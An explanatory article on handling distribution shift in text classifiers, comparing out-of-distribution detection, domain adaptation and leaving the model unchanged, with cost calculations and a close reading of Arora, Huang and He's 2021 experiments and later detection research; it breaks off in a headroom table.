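# Domain adaptation or out-of-distribution detection when a classifier generalises well

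## Three ways to respond when inputs change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it receives in use. It matters for classifiers, programs that give each input one label from a fixed list, because the accuracy developers measure before release describes only the earlier data. Two fields of research address this problem. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores each input by how unlike the training data it seems and flags those beyond a threshold, often so that a person can take over. Domain adaptation uses data from the new setting to change the model so that it performs better there. Either is clearly useful when accuracy collapses. For cases where the inputs look quite different but accuracy barely changes, Arora, Huang and He (2021) suggested in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* that adaptation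 might be a better aim than detection. A third option is to leave the model unchanged, which takes little work.

### One classifier, two kinds of change

Suppose a company trains a classifier to recognise a hundred dishes in photographs from a recipe website, then puts it into a phone app. The website's photographs are the source, the data the model learned from. The photographs that users send are the target. Many of them show the same hundred dishes, but taken in dim restaurants through a cheap lens. A few are selfies. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use selfies as an example in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* to show why a food classifier needs some way to refuse an input.

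Dim light is a background shift, a change in features that have no bearing on the label. The selfies are a semantic shift, a change in the features that determine the label, which most often means that inputs come from classes absent from the training data. Arora, Huang and He formalise the difference by splitting an input into semantic features s, whose distribution depends on the label y, and background features b, whose distribution does not, so p(b | y) = p(b). A background shift changes p(b) and a semantic shift changes p(s). They describe the clean split as a simplification and, because the two shifts can occur together, sort real datasets by whichever is more prominent.

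Background shift is one kind of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while the relation between input and label, P(Y | X), stays the same. Covariate shift also includes adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model. The term "semantic shift" is used less consistently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a change in P(Y | X), which covers more than the emergence of new classes, though that is also the paper's central case.

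A background shift doesn't change the correct label, but it can still cause errors if the model has learned to rely on the background. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on images of dogs in front of grass, then tested on a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. A model that relies on the grass will fail here, even though the features that make the animal a dog are still present. A background shift can therefore reduce accuracy a lot or not at all, and the only way to find out is to measure it.

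Generalisation cannot be measured on new classes, because every answer the classifier can give is wrong. The app's classifier computes a probability for each of its hundred dishes and returns the dish with the highest. Those probabilities sum to one, with none left over for "something else", so a selfie is labelled as lasagne or some other dish. If a share q of the inputs belongs to new classes, accuracy cannot exceed 1 − q. Better generalisation does not raise this limit, because generalising means giving the old labels correctly to inputs that look new, and it adds no labels. Yang and colleagues therefore hold that a model should make no prediction on a new class, and they note that researchers more commonly use covariate shift to test how well a model generalises.

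### Keeping, adapting and abstaining

Keeping means using the source model unchanged. It needs no new data or extra components, but someone still has to check whether accuracy has dropped.

Adaptation needs target data, but the type of data depends on the method. Supervised adaptation trains the model further on target examples that people have labelled. Unsupervised adaptation uses unlabelled target inputs, usually together with the labelled source data. Test-time adaptation (TTA) updates the model during deployment, using the unlabelled inputs as they arrive. Neither unsupervised adaptation nor TTA can name a new class. Tamang and colleagues list variants such as open-set adaptation, which allow for target classes that the source lacked, but without a label for the selfies, these methods can at most separate them from the known classes.

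Abstention means withholding a prediction and passing the input to a fallback, such as a human reviewer or a message asking the user for another photograph. It also needs a threshold for deciding when to abstain. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. Ambiguity rejection covers inputs for which the model cannot determine the right label. For example, two stews may look identical in a photograph, and more photographs of stew will not help. Novelty rejection covers inputs that are too different from anything in the training data.

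Most classifiers are discriminative models, which predict a label from an input without modelling how inputs are distributed. Hendrickx and colleagues conclude that such a model can support ambiguity rejection through its confidence, but cannot by itself establish that an input is novel. Novelty rejection therefore tends to rely on a separate filter in front of the classifier. The filter works with any classifier, and a team can add it to a system already in use, but it has no information about where the classifier goes wrong. This is a severe weakness under a harmless background shift, because the filter will reject a dim photograph of lasagne that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

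Much of the argument between detection and adaptation comes from confusing detection with abstention. A detector flags an input, and what to do with that input is a separate decision. Arora, Huang and He mention asking for human feedback and gathering more information as well as abstaining. The company could also log flagged photographs, or have annotators label a sample of them and adapt the model on the result. Yang and colleagues describe novelty detection as a tradition that treats unfamiliar inputs as useful material for later learning. Adaptation therefore competes with rejecting flagged inputs rather than with detection itself.

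Abstention does not require an out-of-distribution detector either. In selective prediction, the model abstains on inputs it is likely to get wrong, whether or not they are unfamiliar.

### What each response costs

To compare the responses, suppose a correct label has a loss of 0, an error a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of c. On the shifted inputs, the source model has error rate e and the adapted model has error rate e′. Adaptation adds a fixed loss k, in the same units as errors, and N shifted inputs will arrive.

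| Response | Total cost on the shifted inputs | Beats keeping only if |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Ne | – |
| Abstain on all of them | Nc | e > c |
| Adapt | Ne′ + k | N(e − e′) > k |

Suppose the app expects 50,000 dim photographs, the classifier errs on 8% of them, and reviewing a photograph counts as a fifth of a mistake (c = 0.2). Measured in mistakes, the loss is 4,000 from keeping the classifier's predictions and 10,000 from rejecting every dim photograph. If adaptation would lower the error rate to 6% and adds a fixed loss of 600, its total loss is 3,600, slightly less than that of keeping. Adaptation breaks even at k / (e − e′) = 600 / (0.08 − 0.06) = 30,000 photographs. If it lowered the error rate only to 7.5%, it would prevent 250 mistakes, too few to offset the fixed loss of 600.

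Setting k is difficult because someone has to express money and labour in errors. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, do this with an exchange rate chosen by the operator. If a model takes five seconds to train and the operator treats that as equal to 150 misclassified queries, each second of training counts as 30 errors. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add that the cost of retraining includes not only computing but also staff time, collecting and cleaning data, and the risk of deploying a new model. Their formulation covers a sequence of decisions over time, and for a single decision at fixed prices it reduces to the inequality in the last row of the table.

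Both papers criticise the common practice of retraining whenever a detector reports a shift. Regol and colleagues found that such triggers work well when retraining takes few resources, but recommend it far too often when it takes many. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis describe an estate agency whose customers ask only about mansions. If the price of studio flats changes, the new data differ from the old and a detector may well report a shift, but retraining would hardly improve the model's answers to the customers' questions.

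The same arithmetic applies to rejection. Suppose a detector flags a share t of the dim photographs, regardless of whether the classifier gets them right, and the app rejects what it flags. Total cost changes by Nt(c − e). With the figures above, each rejection adds 0.12 on average, so a detector that catches half the dim photographs adds 3,000 to the total cost, and a better one that catches all of them adds 6,000. For selfies, the error rate is 1, so each rejection reduces the total cost by 0.8.

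The model simplifies by giving every error the same penalty, which would be clearly wrong for a tumour classifier, because a missed cancer and a false alarm are very different mistakes. The penalty for abstaining may also vary, though Hendrickx and colleagues observe that the literature typically treats it as constant.

### Chow's rule

Chow's rule is less crude than rejecting every shifted input. It applies the same comparison to each input separately and abstains when the probability of error exceeds c. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a statistical decision problem, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave a general relation between the error and rejection rates under the optimal rule.

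Let r(x) be the probability that the model's best label for input x is wrong, which is one minus the probability of the most likely class. Answering has an expected loss of r(x) and abstaining has a loss of c, so abstaining is better when r(x) > c. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) have the system abstain when the top class has a probability of at most 1 − c. This differs only at exact equality, where both choices have the same expected loss. With only two classes, the top probability is at least one half, so abstaining has no benefit when c is 0.5 or more. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) extends the rule to errors with unequal losses, where the system abstains once the expected loss on an input reaches c.

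Under the rule, each input costs the smaller of r(x) and c. The average cost is therefore at most e, the average of r(x), and at most c. So the rule never does worse than keeping or blanket rejection, and it can do much better than either. Suppose the classifier's 8% error rate on dim photographs combines a 2% rate on nine-tenths of them with a 62% rate on the murkiest tenth. Abstaining on the murkiest tenth costs 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.038 per photograph, or 1,900 over the 50,000. That is about half the cost of adapting, and abstaining and adapting could be combined.

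However, Chow's rule assumes that r(x) is the true probability. Hendrickx and colleagues consider the rule inappropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data, which in practice they always are. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a different threshold for each class as a partial remedy. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that a system need only establish whether the top probability is above or below 1 − c; with c = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. This helps when the errors are small, but not when a model assigns 0.95 to dim photographs and gets only 70% of them right. A shift in the inputs could produce a gap that large.

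New classes are the extreme case. The true probability of error on a selfie is 1, so Chow's rule should reject it at any c below 1. But the model's probabilities cover only the hundred dishes, and Yang and colleagues report that models can assign unknown classes to known ones with high confidence. If that happened with the selfie, an app that used those probabilities in Chow's rule would label it. This is the best reason to have a detector that uses something other than those probabilities.

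### Scoring detectors and abstainers

Papers on detection mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the chance that the detector scores a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random source input, so guessing gives 50%. If three OOD inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for unfamiliarity, and two source inputs score 0.5 and 0.2, the detector orders five of the six possible pairs correctly and its AUROC is 83%.

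AUROC does not depend on whether the classifier labels these inputs correctly. A detector could reach an AUROC of 98% on the app's dim photographs, and rejecting photographs based on its output would still lose money on average.

Systems that abstain are usually measured by coverage, the share of inputs on which the system gives a prediction, and by accuracy on that share. In the example of the murky tenth, coverage is 90% and accuracy on the answered photographs rises from 92% to 98%. Neither number means much alone, because a system can raise its accuracy by answering only the easiest inputs. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the common way to show this trade-off, a curve of the error rate against the reject rate as the threshold changes. A point on that curve and a value for c together give a cost, which can be compared with the cost of keeping or adapting the classifier.

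### A small drop can hide a large headroom

People usually say a classifier generalises well when its accuracy drop is small, meaning that it is nearly as accurate on the target data as on the source test data. The value of adaptation depends instead on headroom, which is how much the classifier's accuracy on the target could improve. Headroom is estimated as the accuracy of a model trained on the target minus the source model's accuracy there.

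In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two as source drop and target drop. They begin with a thought experiment about three domains, A, B and C. A model trained and tested in the same domain would score 90 on A, 80 on B and 70 on C.

| Move | Score on source | Score on target | Score of a target-trained model | Drop | Headroom |
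|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| C to A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 |
| C to B | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 |

The drop equals the headroom plus the difference in difficulty between the domains, which is the source-trained model's score on the source domain minus the target-trained model's score on the target domain. From A to C, the model loses 15 points, and adaptation can't recover any of them because the loss comes from C being harder. From C to A, the model gains 15 points, so an observer would see no problem, but a model trained on A would still score 5 points higher.

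Mahadevan and Mathioudakis give a clear example of the A-to-C pattern. The training data and the relation between inputs and labels stay fixed, but the queries drift towards the boundary between two classes, where the model makes more mistakes. The error rate rises, but retraining on the same data would produce the same model.

Calderon and colleagues measured drop and headroom in more than 14,000 domain shifts, using 21 language models and seven tasks. They scored the classification tasks by F1, which combines precision and recall. Among fine-tuned models, which are trained further on labelled examples of the task, the most common pattern in most tasks was a positive drop with positive headroom, but many shifts with positive headroom showed no drop. In natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), differences in difficulty accounted for 83% of the variance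 in the drop and 6% of the variance in headroom. In sentiment classification, the figures were 34% and 8%. On that task, RoBERTa-Large lost about 3 points on average when it changed domain, with a worst drop of 13.9 points and a largest headroom of 19.8.

Adaptation may gain more than the headroom, because an adapted model draws on both source and target data, while the comparison model saw only the target. Headroom also depends on how many labelled target examples the comparison model had, which is why Calderon and colleagues gave every domain in a task the same amount of training data. Headroom is still useful as a rough screen. If N times the headroom, written as a fraction, is less than k, adaptation will probably not be worthwhile. But measuring headroom takes enough labelled target data to train a model, and a team with that much has already incurred a good part of k.

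## Film reviews and textual inference: the experiment that raised the question

Before 2021, researchers often tested OOD detectors for text on datasets from unrelated tasks, such as film reviews and pairs of sentences about logical inference. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He argue that such unrelated inputs are rare in deployment, because people usually know what a classifier is for. They therefore compared only datasets that share a task. Of their fourteen main pairs of source and target data, twelve are background shifts and two are semantic shifts. Eight further pairs use challenge sets, which other researchers had built to make models fail. For the background shifts, they reported the classifier's accuracy on the target data as well as the detectors' performance, and those accuracies led them to suggest adaptation.

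### Why confidence should ignore the background

Arora, Huang and He compare two families of detectors. Calibration methods flag inputs on which the classifier's confidence is low. Density methods estimate how probable an input is under the source distribution and flag improbable inputs.

Their split of an input x into semantic features s and background features b predicts how each family should behave. By Bayes' rule, the probability of label y given the input is

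p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y)
= p(b | y) p(s | y) p(y)
= p(b) p(s | y) p(y)
∝ p(s | y) p(y).

The third line uses the definition of background features, p(b | y) = p(b). The factor p(b) is then the same for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. A classifier that had learned the true p(y | x) would be equally confident about "beautifully told" in a film review and in a book review. In the density, p(x) = p(s) p(b), the factor p(b) does not cancel, so a change in either factor can make an input look improbable.

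The second line requires s and b to be independent within each class, which is slightly stronger than the assumptions Arora, Huang and He state. Real text can violate this requirement. "Unpredictable" is praise for a plot but a complaint about a car's steering, so the topic affects what the word implies about sentiment even if the topic alone doesn't predict sentiment. The derivation also assumes an ideal classifier, but a trained one may have learned to use the background.

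The first test of the idea was a simulation where the true probabilities are known. Each input is 200 numbers and belongs to one of two equally likely classes. Every number is Gaussian with a variance of 1. The semantic features have a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, while the background features have a mean of 0 in both. The best classifier adds up the semantic features and chooses the class by the sign of the total.

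They added a constant α to every background feature to produce a background shift. This doesn't change the classifier's total, so its confidence and accuracy stay the same, and a detector based on confidence remains at chance however large α is. But the density falls quickly. With 160 background features and α = 0.5, for example, the log density drops by 160 × 0.5² / 2 = 20 on average, about twice its standard deviation on source inputs.

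For the semantic shift, they used 40 semantic and 160 background features and varied how many semantic features the source and target shared. Both detectors were at chance when all the semantic features matched and nearly perfect when none did. In between, confidence generally worked better than density. The density score includes random variation from the 160 unshifted background features, which makes a change in the other 40 harder to detect.

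### The two detectors

For the calibration method, Arora, Huang and He fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model often used to build text classifiers, on labelled source data. The model's final step, the softmax function, turns its raw scores for the labels into probabilities. The detector's score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the chosen label. If a review gets 0.97 for "positive" and 0.03 for "negative", the score is 0.97.

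For the density method, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a model that predicts text one token at a time, on the source text. A token is a word or part of a word. The score is perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ),

where T is the number of tokens. If GPT-2 assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. High perplexity marks unfamiliar text.

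The log probability must be divided by T because every extra token lowers a text's probability, so long texts look less likely than short ones whatever they are about. Arora, Huang and He also tried the log probability without this division, using a detector trained on the paragraph-long film reviews in IMDB and tested on the one- or two-sentence film reviews in SST-2. The AUROC was close to zero, because the short unfamiliar texts nearly always had a higher probability than the long familiar ones.

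The two models were similar in size, with 110 million parameters in RoBERTa and 117 million in GPT-2. For comparison, the experiment included an "oracle", a simple word-count classifier trained to tell source examples from target examples. A real detector wouldn't have target examples to train on.

### Twelve background shifts

Three of the datasets, SST-2, IMDB and Yelp (reviews of businesses), are for sentiment classification, where the label is positive or negative. The other three are for natural language inference. SNLI and MNLI have three labels: the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. RTE has only two, so the evaluation merged "contradicts" and "neither" whenever RTE was involved.

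The table orders the pairs by accuracy drop, with gains shown as negative drops.

| Source → target | Accuracy on source | Accuracy on target | Drop | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE → SNLI | 75.1 | 82.0 | −6.9 | 81.2 | 45.1 |
| RTE → MNLI | 75.1 | 77.3 | −2.2 | 81.4 | 55.5 |
| SST-2 → Yelp | 93.8 | 94.4 | −0.6 | 98.7 | 57.5 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 95.5 | 95.4 | 0.1 | 77.9 | 67.1 |
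| SST-2 → IMDB | 93.8 | 92.0 | 1.8 | 97.9 | 66.2 |
| MNLI → SNLI | 84.8 | 80.4 | 4.4 | 75.7 | 56.1 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 98.2 | 93.2 | 5.0 | 86.6 | 61.8 |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 95.5 | 89.2 | 6.3 | 96.9 | 82.6 |
| MNLI → RTE | 84.8 | 76.5 | 8.3 | 68.0 | 76.5 |
| Yelp → SST-2 | 98.2 | 88.9 | 9.3 | 98.9 | 85.9 |
| SNLI → MNLI | 90.1 | 77.9 | 12.2 | 96.7 | 75.6 |
| SNLI → RTE | 90.1 | 67.5 | 22.6 | 94.6 | 78.7 |

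Perplexity detected the shift better than confidence on every pair except MNLI to RTE, whether or not the shift reduced accuracy. The classifier trained on SST-2 was slightly more accurate on Yelp than on its own test data, yet perplexity separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 98.7%. On SNLI to RTE, where accuracy fell by 22.6 points, the AUROC was 94.6%.

Softmax AUROC tracks the drop in accuracy much more closely than perplexity AUROC does. It was at most 67.1% in the seven pairs where accuracy fell by 5 points or less, and at least 75.6% in the other five. The rank correlation between accuracy drop and AUROC is about 0.83 for softmax and 0.20 for perplexity. Twelve pairs built from six datasets are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the difference between them is large.

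Arora, Huang and He attribute the low softmax scores to calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the inputs to which it assigns 80% confidence. If a calibrated model is as accurate on the target as on the source, its average confidence is the same on both, which gives the detector little basis for distinguishing them.

A simplified example shows how poorly a confidence-based detector can separate two datasets when a calibrated classifier is about equally accurate on both. Suppose the classifier has only two levels of confidence, 98% on easy inputs and 60% on hard ones. An accuracy of 93.8% on SST-2 would require 89% of the reviews to be easy, and 92.0% on IMDB would require 84%. The detector's AUROC would then be 50% plus half the difference between those shares, or about 52%. The measured value was 66.2%, so RoBERTa's confidence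 seems to have changed more than its accuracy did, perhaps because it had learned something about the background. For SNLI to RTE, the same calculation gives 80%, close to the measured 78.7%, though the match is partly luck, since quite different distributions of confidence can have the same average.

An AUROC below 50% also fits this account. The model trained on RTE was more accurate on SNLI than on RTE, and the softmax detector's AUROC was 45.1%, so the unfamiliar SNLI inputs tended to get higher confidence than the familiar RTE inputs.

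MNLI is a cleaner test because its sentence pairs come from several genres but share the same three-label task. Arora, Huang and He used five genres: fiction, government documents, telephone conversations, travel writing and articles from the magazine *Slate*. They trained on one genre and tested on each of the others, for twenty train-test combinations. The largest accuracy drop was 6.4 points, and the model trained on *Slate* did better on all four other genres than on its own. The AUROC for detecting text from the new genre was 45.3% to 59.2% with softmax scores and 60.6% to 92.7% with perplexity.

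Their claim that the classifiers "tend to generalize well" fits these genre shifts and most of the sentiment pairs, but not SNLI to MNLI or SNLI to RTE. Both are background shifts in their scheme, and both caused large losses.

### What rejecting a thousand film reviews would cost

Suppose the classifier trained on SST-2 receives 1,000 IMDB reviews. At 92.0% accuracy, it labels 920 correctly and 80 incorrectly. A detector flags 95% of the reviews, regardless of whether the label is right, and the system rejects every flagged review. The system discards 874 correct answers to avoid 76 errors.

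If an abstention is c times as bad as an error, the 950 rejections are as bad as 950c errors and prevent 76. Rejection is therefore worthwhile only when c is below 76 / 950 = 8%, the classifier's error rate. With c = 0.2, the value used for the food app, the rejections would be as bad as 190 errors and would still prevent only 76. The assumption that flags are unrelated to errors makes little difference. If the 950 flagged reviews included all 80 errors, the break-even point would rise only to 8.4%.

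Detectors also reject familiar inputs. Arora, Huang and He found that a perplexity threshold low enough to catch 95% of IMDB reviews also flagged 8.6% of SST-2 reviews. A system using that threshold would reject 86 of every 1,000 SST-2 reviews, about 81 of which it would have labelled correctly. The softmax detector was far worse by this measure, flagging 76.5% of SST-2 reviews.

On the inference pairs where generalisation failed, the model trained on SNLI is wrong on 22.1% of MNLI and 32.5% of RTE, so at c = 0.2 rejecting everything from either dataset would be worthwhile. Perplexity is a good detector for both SST-2 to IMDB and SNLI to RTE, but an operator cannot tell from its scores that rejection loses money in the first case and saves it in the second.

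### New classes

To test semantic shift, Arora, Huang and He trained on some of the classes in a dataset (the source) and treated the rest as new (the target). For HuffPost news articles, the five most frequent categories were the source and the other 36 were the target. For DBPedia, a collection of Wikipedia entries sorted by type, four classes were the source and ten were the target.

| Source → target | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, oracle |
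|---|---|---|---|
| News, top 5 → other 36 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.0 |
| DBPedia, first 4 → other 10 | 75.4 | 88.8 | 99.6 |

Here the ranking reverses and confidence does better, as in the simulation. On the news articles, confidence even beats the oracle, so the oracle is only a rough guide to the best possible result.

Even so, to catch 95% of the entries from new DBPedia classes, perplexity had to flag 78.3% of the familiar entries, and softmax had to flag even more. Softmax still had the higher AUROC because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

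Two controlled experiments on real text gave the same pattern. The first added up to 200 words of unrelated text to SST-2 reviews, taken from Wikipedia for the source and from online comments for the target. Perplexity distinguished source from target better as the added passages grew longer. The second started with 40 news categories in the source and moved them to the target ten at a time. Softmax improved as the number of new classes increased.

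### Larger models and challenge sets

Larger models nearly closed the gap between the two detectors on IMDB to Yelp, a background shift. Replacing RoBERTa with a version about three times as large raised the softmax AUROC from 67.1% to 74.5%, while a larger GPT-2 lowered the perplexity AUROC from 77.9% to 75.5%. On the news categories, neither detector changed by more than 1.5 points. Arora, Huang and He speculate that the larger classifier had learned some background features. If so, the derivation describes larger classifiers less well. The evidence comes from one background pair, and they did not report the larger classifier's accuracy on it.

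The challenge sets test what happens when a classifier has learned a shortcut. In HANS, the second sentence reuses the words of the first without following from it, as in "The judge thanked the clerk" and "The clerk thanked the judge". A model that treats shared words as a sign of implication will get these wrong. The stress tests modify MNLI examples by rule, mostly by adding phrases that shouldn't affect the answer. For counterfactual IMDB, annotators reversed the sentiment of each review by changing as little of it as they could.

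| Source | Challenge set | Change | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Counterfactual IMDB | Small edits that reverse the label | 53.5 | 63.7 |
| MNLI | HANS | Shared words, no implication | 98.3 | 55.0 |
| MNLI | Negation | Adds "and false is not true" | 44.5 | 60.5 |
| MNLI | Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" | 42.4 | 61.7 |
| MNLI | Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" five times | 19.6 | 51.6 |
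| MNLI | Spelling errors | Misspells one word | 43.9 | 57.7 |
| MNLI | Antonym | Swaps in an opposite | 4.5 | 55.3 |
| MNLI | Numerical reasoning | Requires reasoning about quantities | 27.5 | 75.8 |

Softmax is near chance on most of these, as it was on the harmless genre shifts, but here Arora, Huang and He attribute the result to overconfidence, because the shortcut is still in the input even though it no longer predicts the label. A softmax AUROC near 50% could therefore mean that a classifier has generalised or, equally, that it is confidently wrong, and only labelled target data would show which.

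Perplexity detects HANS examples, whose sentences come from templates, but fails badly on repetitive text. Each antonym example pairs a sentence with a near copy of itself, which GPT-2 predicts easily. The AUROC of 4.5% means that perplexity ranked the altered examples as more familiar than the originals almost every time. The researchers point out that an attacker could use repetition to evade such a detector.

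HANS also exposes a weakness in the paper's categories. The paper lists HANS as a background shift because of its unusual syntax. But word overlap correlates with the label in the training data, so by the paper's definition it isn't a background feature, and elsewhere the paper calls it a "spurious semantic feature". The split between s and b depends on which data one uses to define it.

### The suggestion, and the case for detection

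Arora, Huang and He conclude from these results that, for shifts mainly in the background, "it might be better to focus on domain adaptation instead of OOD detection". They also give reasons to keep working on detection. Adaptation usually needs data from the target domain, whereas their detectors use none and should guard against unforeseen kinds of shift. They also think detection may matter more in safety-critical uses, such as healthcare, where a wrong prediction has more serious consequences.

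Both reasons fit the cost comparison. Without target data, adaptation is impossible or its fixed cost k is very high. More harmful errors reduce c, the cost of an abstention relative to an error. If c is 1%, rejecting every IMDB review is better than accepting an 8% error rate, even though 92% of the rejected answers were right.

Arora, Huang and He give no direct evidence for their suggestion, because they did not train any classifier further on target data or measure how accuracy changed when a system rejected the flagged inputs. A small accuracy drop is a reason to doubt that rejection helps, but not evidence that adaptation does. Comparing rows of their table does give a rough estimate of how much adaptation could improve accuracy. Their results on SST-2 to Yelp would also fit keeping the classifier unchanged, an option they do not discuss.

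### Detection in text after 2021

Later researchers built much better detectors of background shift. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) used RoBERTa without fine-tuning it on the source task. The model represents each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the detector measures how far that embedding lies from the source data. One version uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, which accounts for how widely the source embeddings vary in each direction.

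On IMDB to SST-2, this detector had an AUROC of 99.6%, compared with 89.3% for the same distance computed from a normally fine-tuned RoBERTa. Uppaal and colleagues explain that a pretrained model places texts from one domain in a single cluster, well apart from other domains. Fine-tuning splits that cluster into one group per class, and unfamiliar texts fall between the groups. Detection worsened during fine-tuning while accuracy on the source data improved, so they suggest stopping fine-tuning early when a system needs both accuracy and detection.

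If the system rejected every review it flagged, the better detector would discard more correct answers on this pair of datasets. At a threshold that accepts 95% of IMDB reviews, the detector without fine-tuning flagged 99.6% of SST-2 and the fine-tuned one flagged 38.2%. Arora, Huang and He's classifier, also a RoBERTa trained on IMDB, labelled 89.2% of SST-2 correctly. At that accuracy, if flags are unrelated to errors, the first detector would discard about 888 correct answers out of 1,000 SST-2 reviews and the second about 341.

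By contrast, fine-tuning improved the detection of new classes within one domain. When Uppaal and colleagues split a news dataset by category, the Mahalanobis detector scored 55.0% without fine-tuning and 87.7% with it. A detector that measures distance to the nearest individual examples instead of class averages rose from 81.6% to 92.5%. The pretrained embeddings separate domains well, but separating classes within a domain takes training on the task.

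Larger models have reduced that second difficulty. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, all of them separated texts from unrelated datasets almost perfectly. On banking requests, half of whose types were new, a detector based on the angle between embeddings scored 89.1% with the smallest model and 95.6% with the largest. Fine-tuning the smallest model on the known types raised its score to 96.4%, compared with 79.3% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large. Mistakes remained on near-synonyms, as when the model took a question about the balance on a bill for one about a bank balance.

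Probability-based detectors also improved. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, took the ratio between a text's probability under a model fine-tuned on the source and its probability under the same model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raises the probability of text that resembles the source but not of other text, and taking the ratio largely cancels effects such as length. With newsgroup posts as the source, SST-2 as the target and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the model, the ratio had an AUROC of 100.0%. The raw probability had an AUROC of 0.8% because the SST-2 texts are much shorter.

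The ratio does not always outperform other methods. On text-message spam, with no spam in the training data, it scored 86.6% and the raw probability scored 96.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to deliberate misspellings that neither version of the model treats as normal language. On CLINC150, a dataset of user requests with many known types, the ratio reached about 92%, while an older method that used the labels of the known types reached 98.2%. Zhang and colleagues also propose an alternative to abstaining, which is to use the ratio to choose whether a specialised or a general model should answer a question.

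In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) tested eight methods that a team can add to an existing system without changing the model. Background shift was among the hardest cases to detect, along with familiar texts whose words they had shuffled. Uppaal and colleagues' account of fine-tuning may partly explain why background shift was harder to detect here than in some other studies, since a method added to a finished classifier often has to work with fine-tuned embeddings or confidences.

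Researchers still disagree about whether a harmless background shift should count as OOD. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) adopts Arora, Huang and He's two categories and treats product reviews as a background shift from SST-2. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) allows any two of its datasets to form an OOD pair, including SST-2 and IMDB, so a detector that flags every IMDB review would do well on its benchmark. Liu and colleagues' LLaMA study left that pair out when SST-2 was the source, because both datasets are for sentiment analysis.

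Uppaal et al. and Liu et al. list classification accuracy as a measure only for the source data, so their results don't settle whether rejecting the flagged texts would help.

By 2026, much of the work on text had moved from classifiers to models that generate text. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that many detectors assume the base model is a classifier, and proposes a detector for summarisation and translation, where a system built to summarise news might receive a recipe. "Unfamiliar" is harder to define for large general models, because their training data is usually secret. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) therefore uses perplexity as a stand-in for unfamiliarity, after checking it against a model with public training data. The study rewrote true and false statements in various ways and tested probes, which are small classifiers that try to tell true from false using a language model's internal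 states. The probes became less accurate as perplexity rose, so unfamiliar text did go with more errors in that setting, unlike in the shift from SST-2 to Yelp.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat each choice of the next token as a classification and adapt OOD techniques to find hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as true. They report strong results on reasoning tasks from a single generated answer, without training a separate detector. They score their method against whether the answer is wrong, which the dataset-pair benchmarks leave out.

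## What adaptation gains on text where accuracy already holds

Arora, Huang and He trained a classifier on every dataset in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, so the reported accuracies can be used to estimate the headroom for adaptation, although the researchers did not calculate it. The classifier trained on SST-2 labels 94.4% of Yelp reviews correctly, and the one trained on Yelp labels 98.2% correctly. That leaves 3.8 points of headroom, even though the SST-2 classifier is no less accurate on Yelp than on SST-2.

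### Headroom in the 2021 results

The same subtraction works for seven other pairs.

| Source → target | Source-trained model on target | Target-trained model on target | Drop | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → Yelp | 94.4 | 98.2 | −0.6 | 3.8 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 95.4 | 98.2 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| SST-2 → IMDB | 92.0 | 95.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| MNLI → SNLI | 80.4 | 90.1 | 4.4 | 9.7 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 93.2 | 95.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
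| IMDB → SST-2 | 89.2 | 93.8 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
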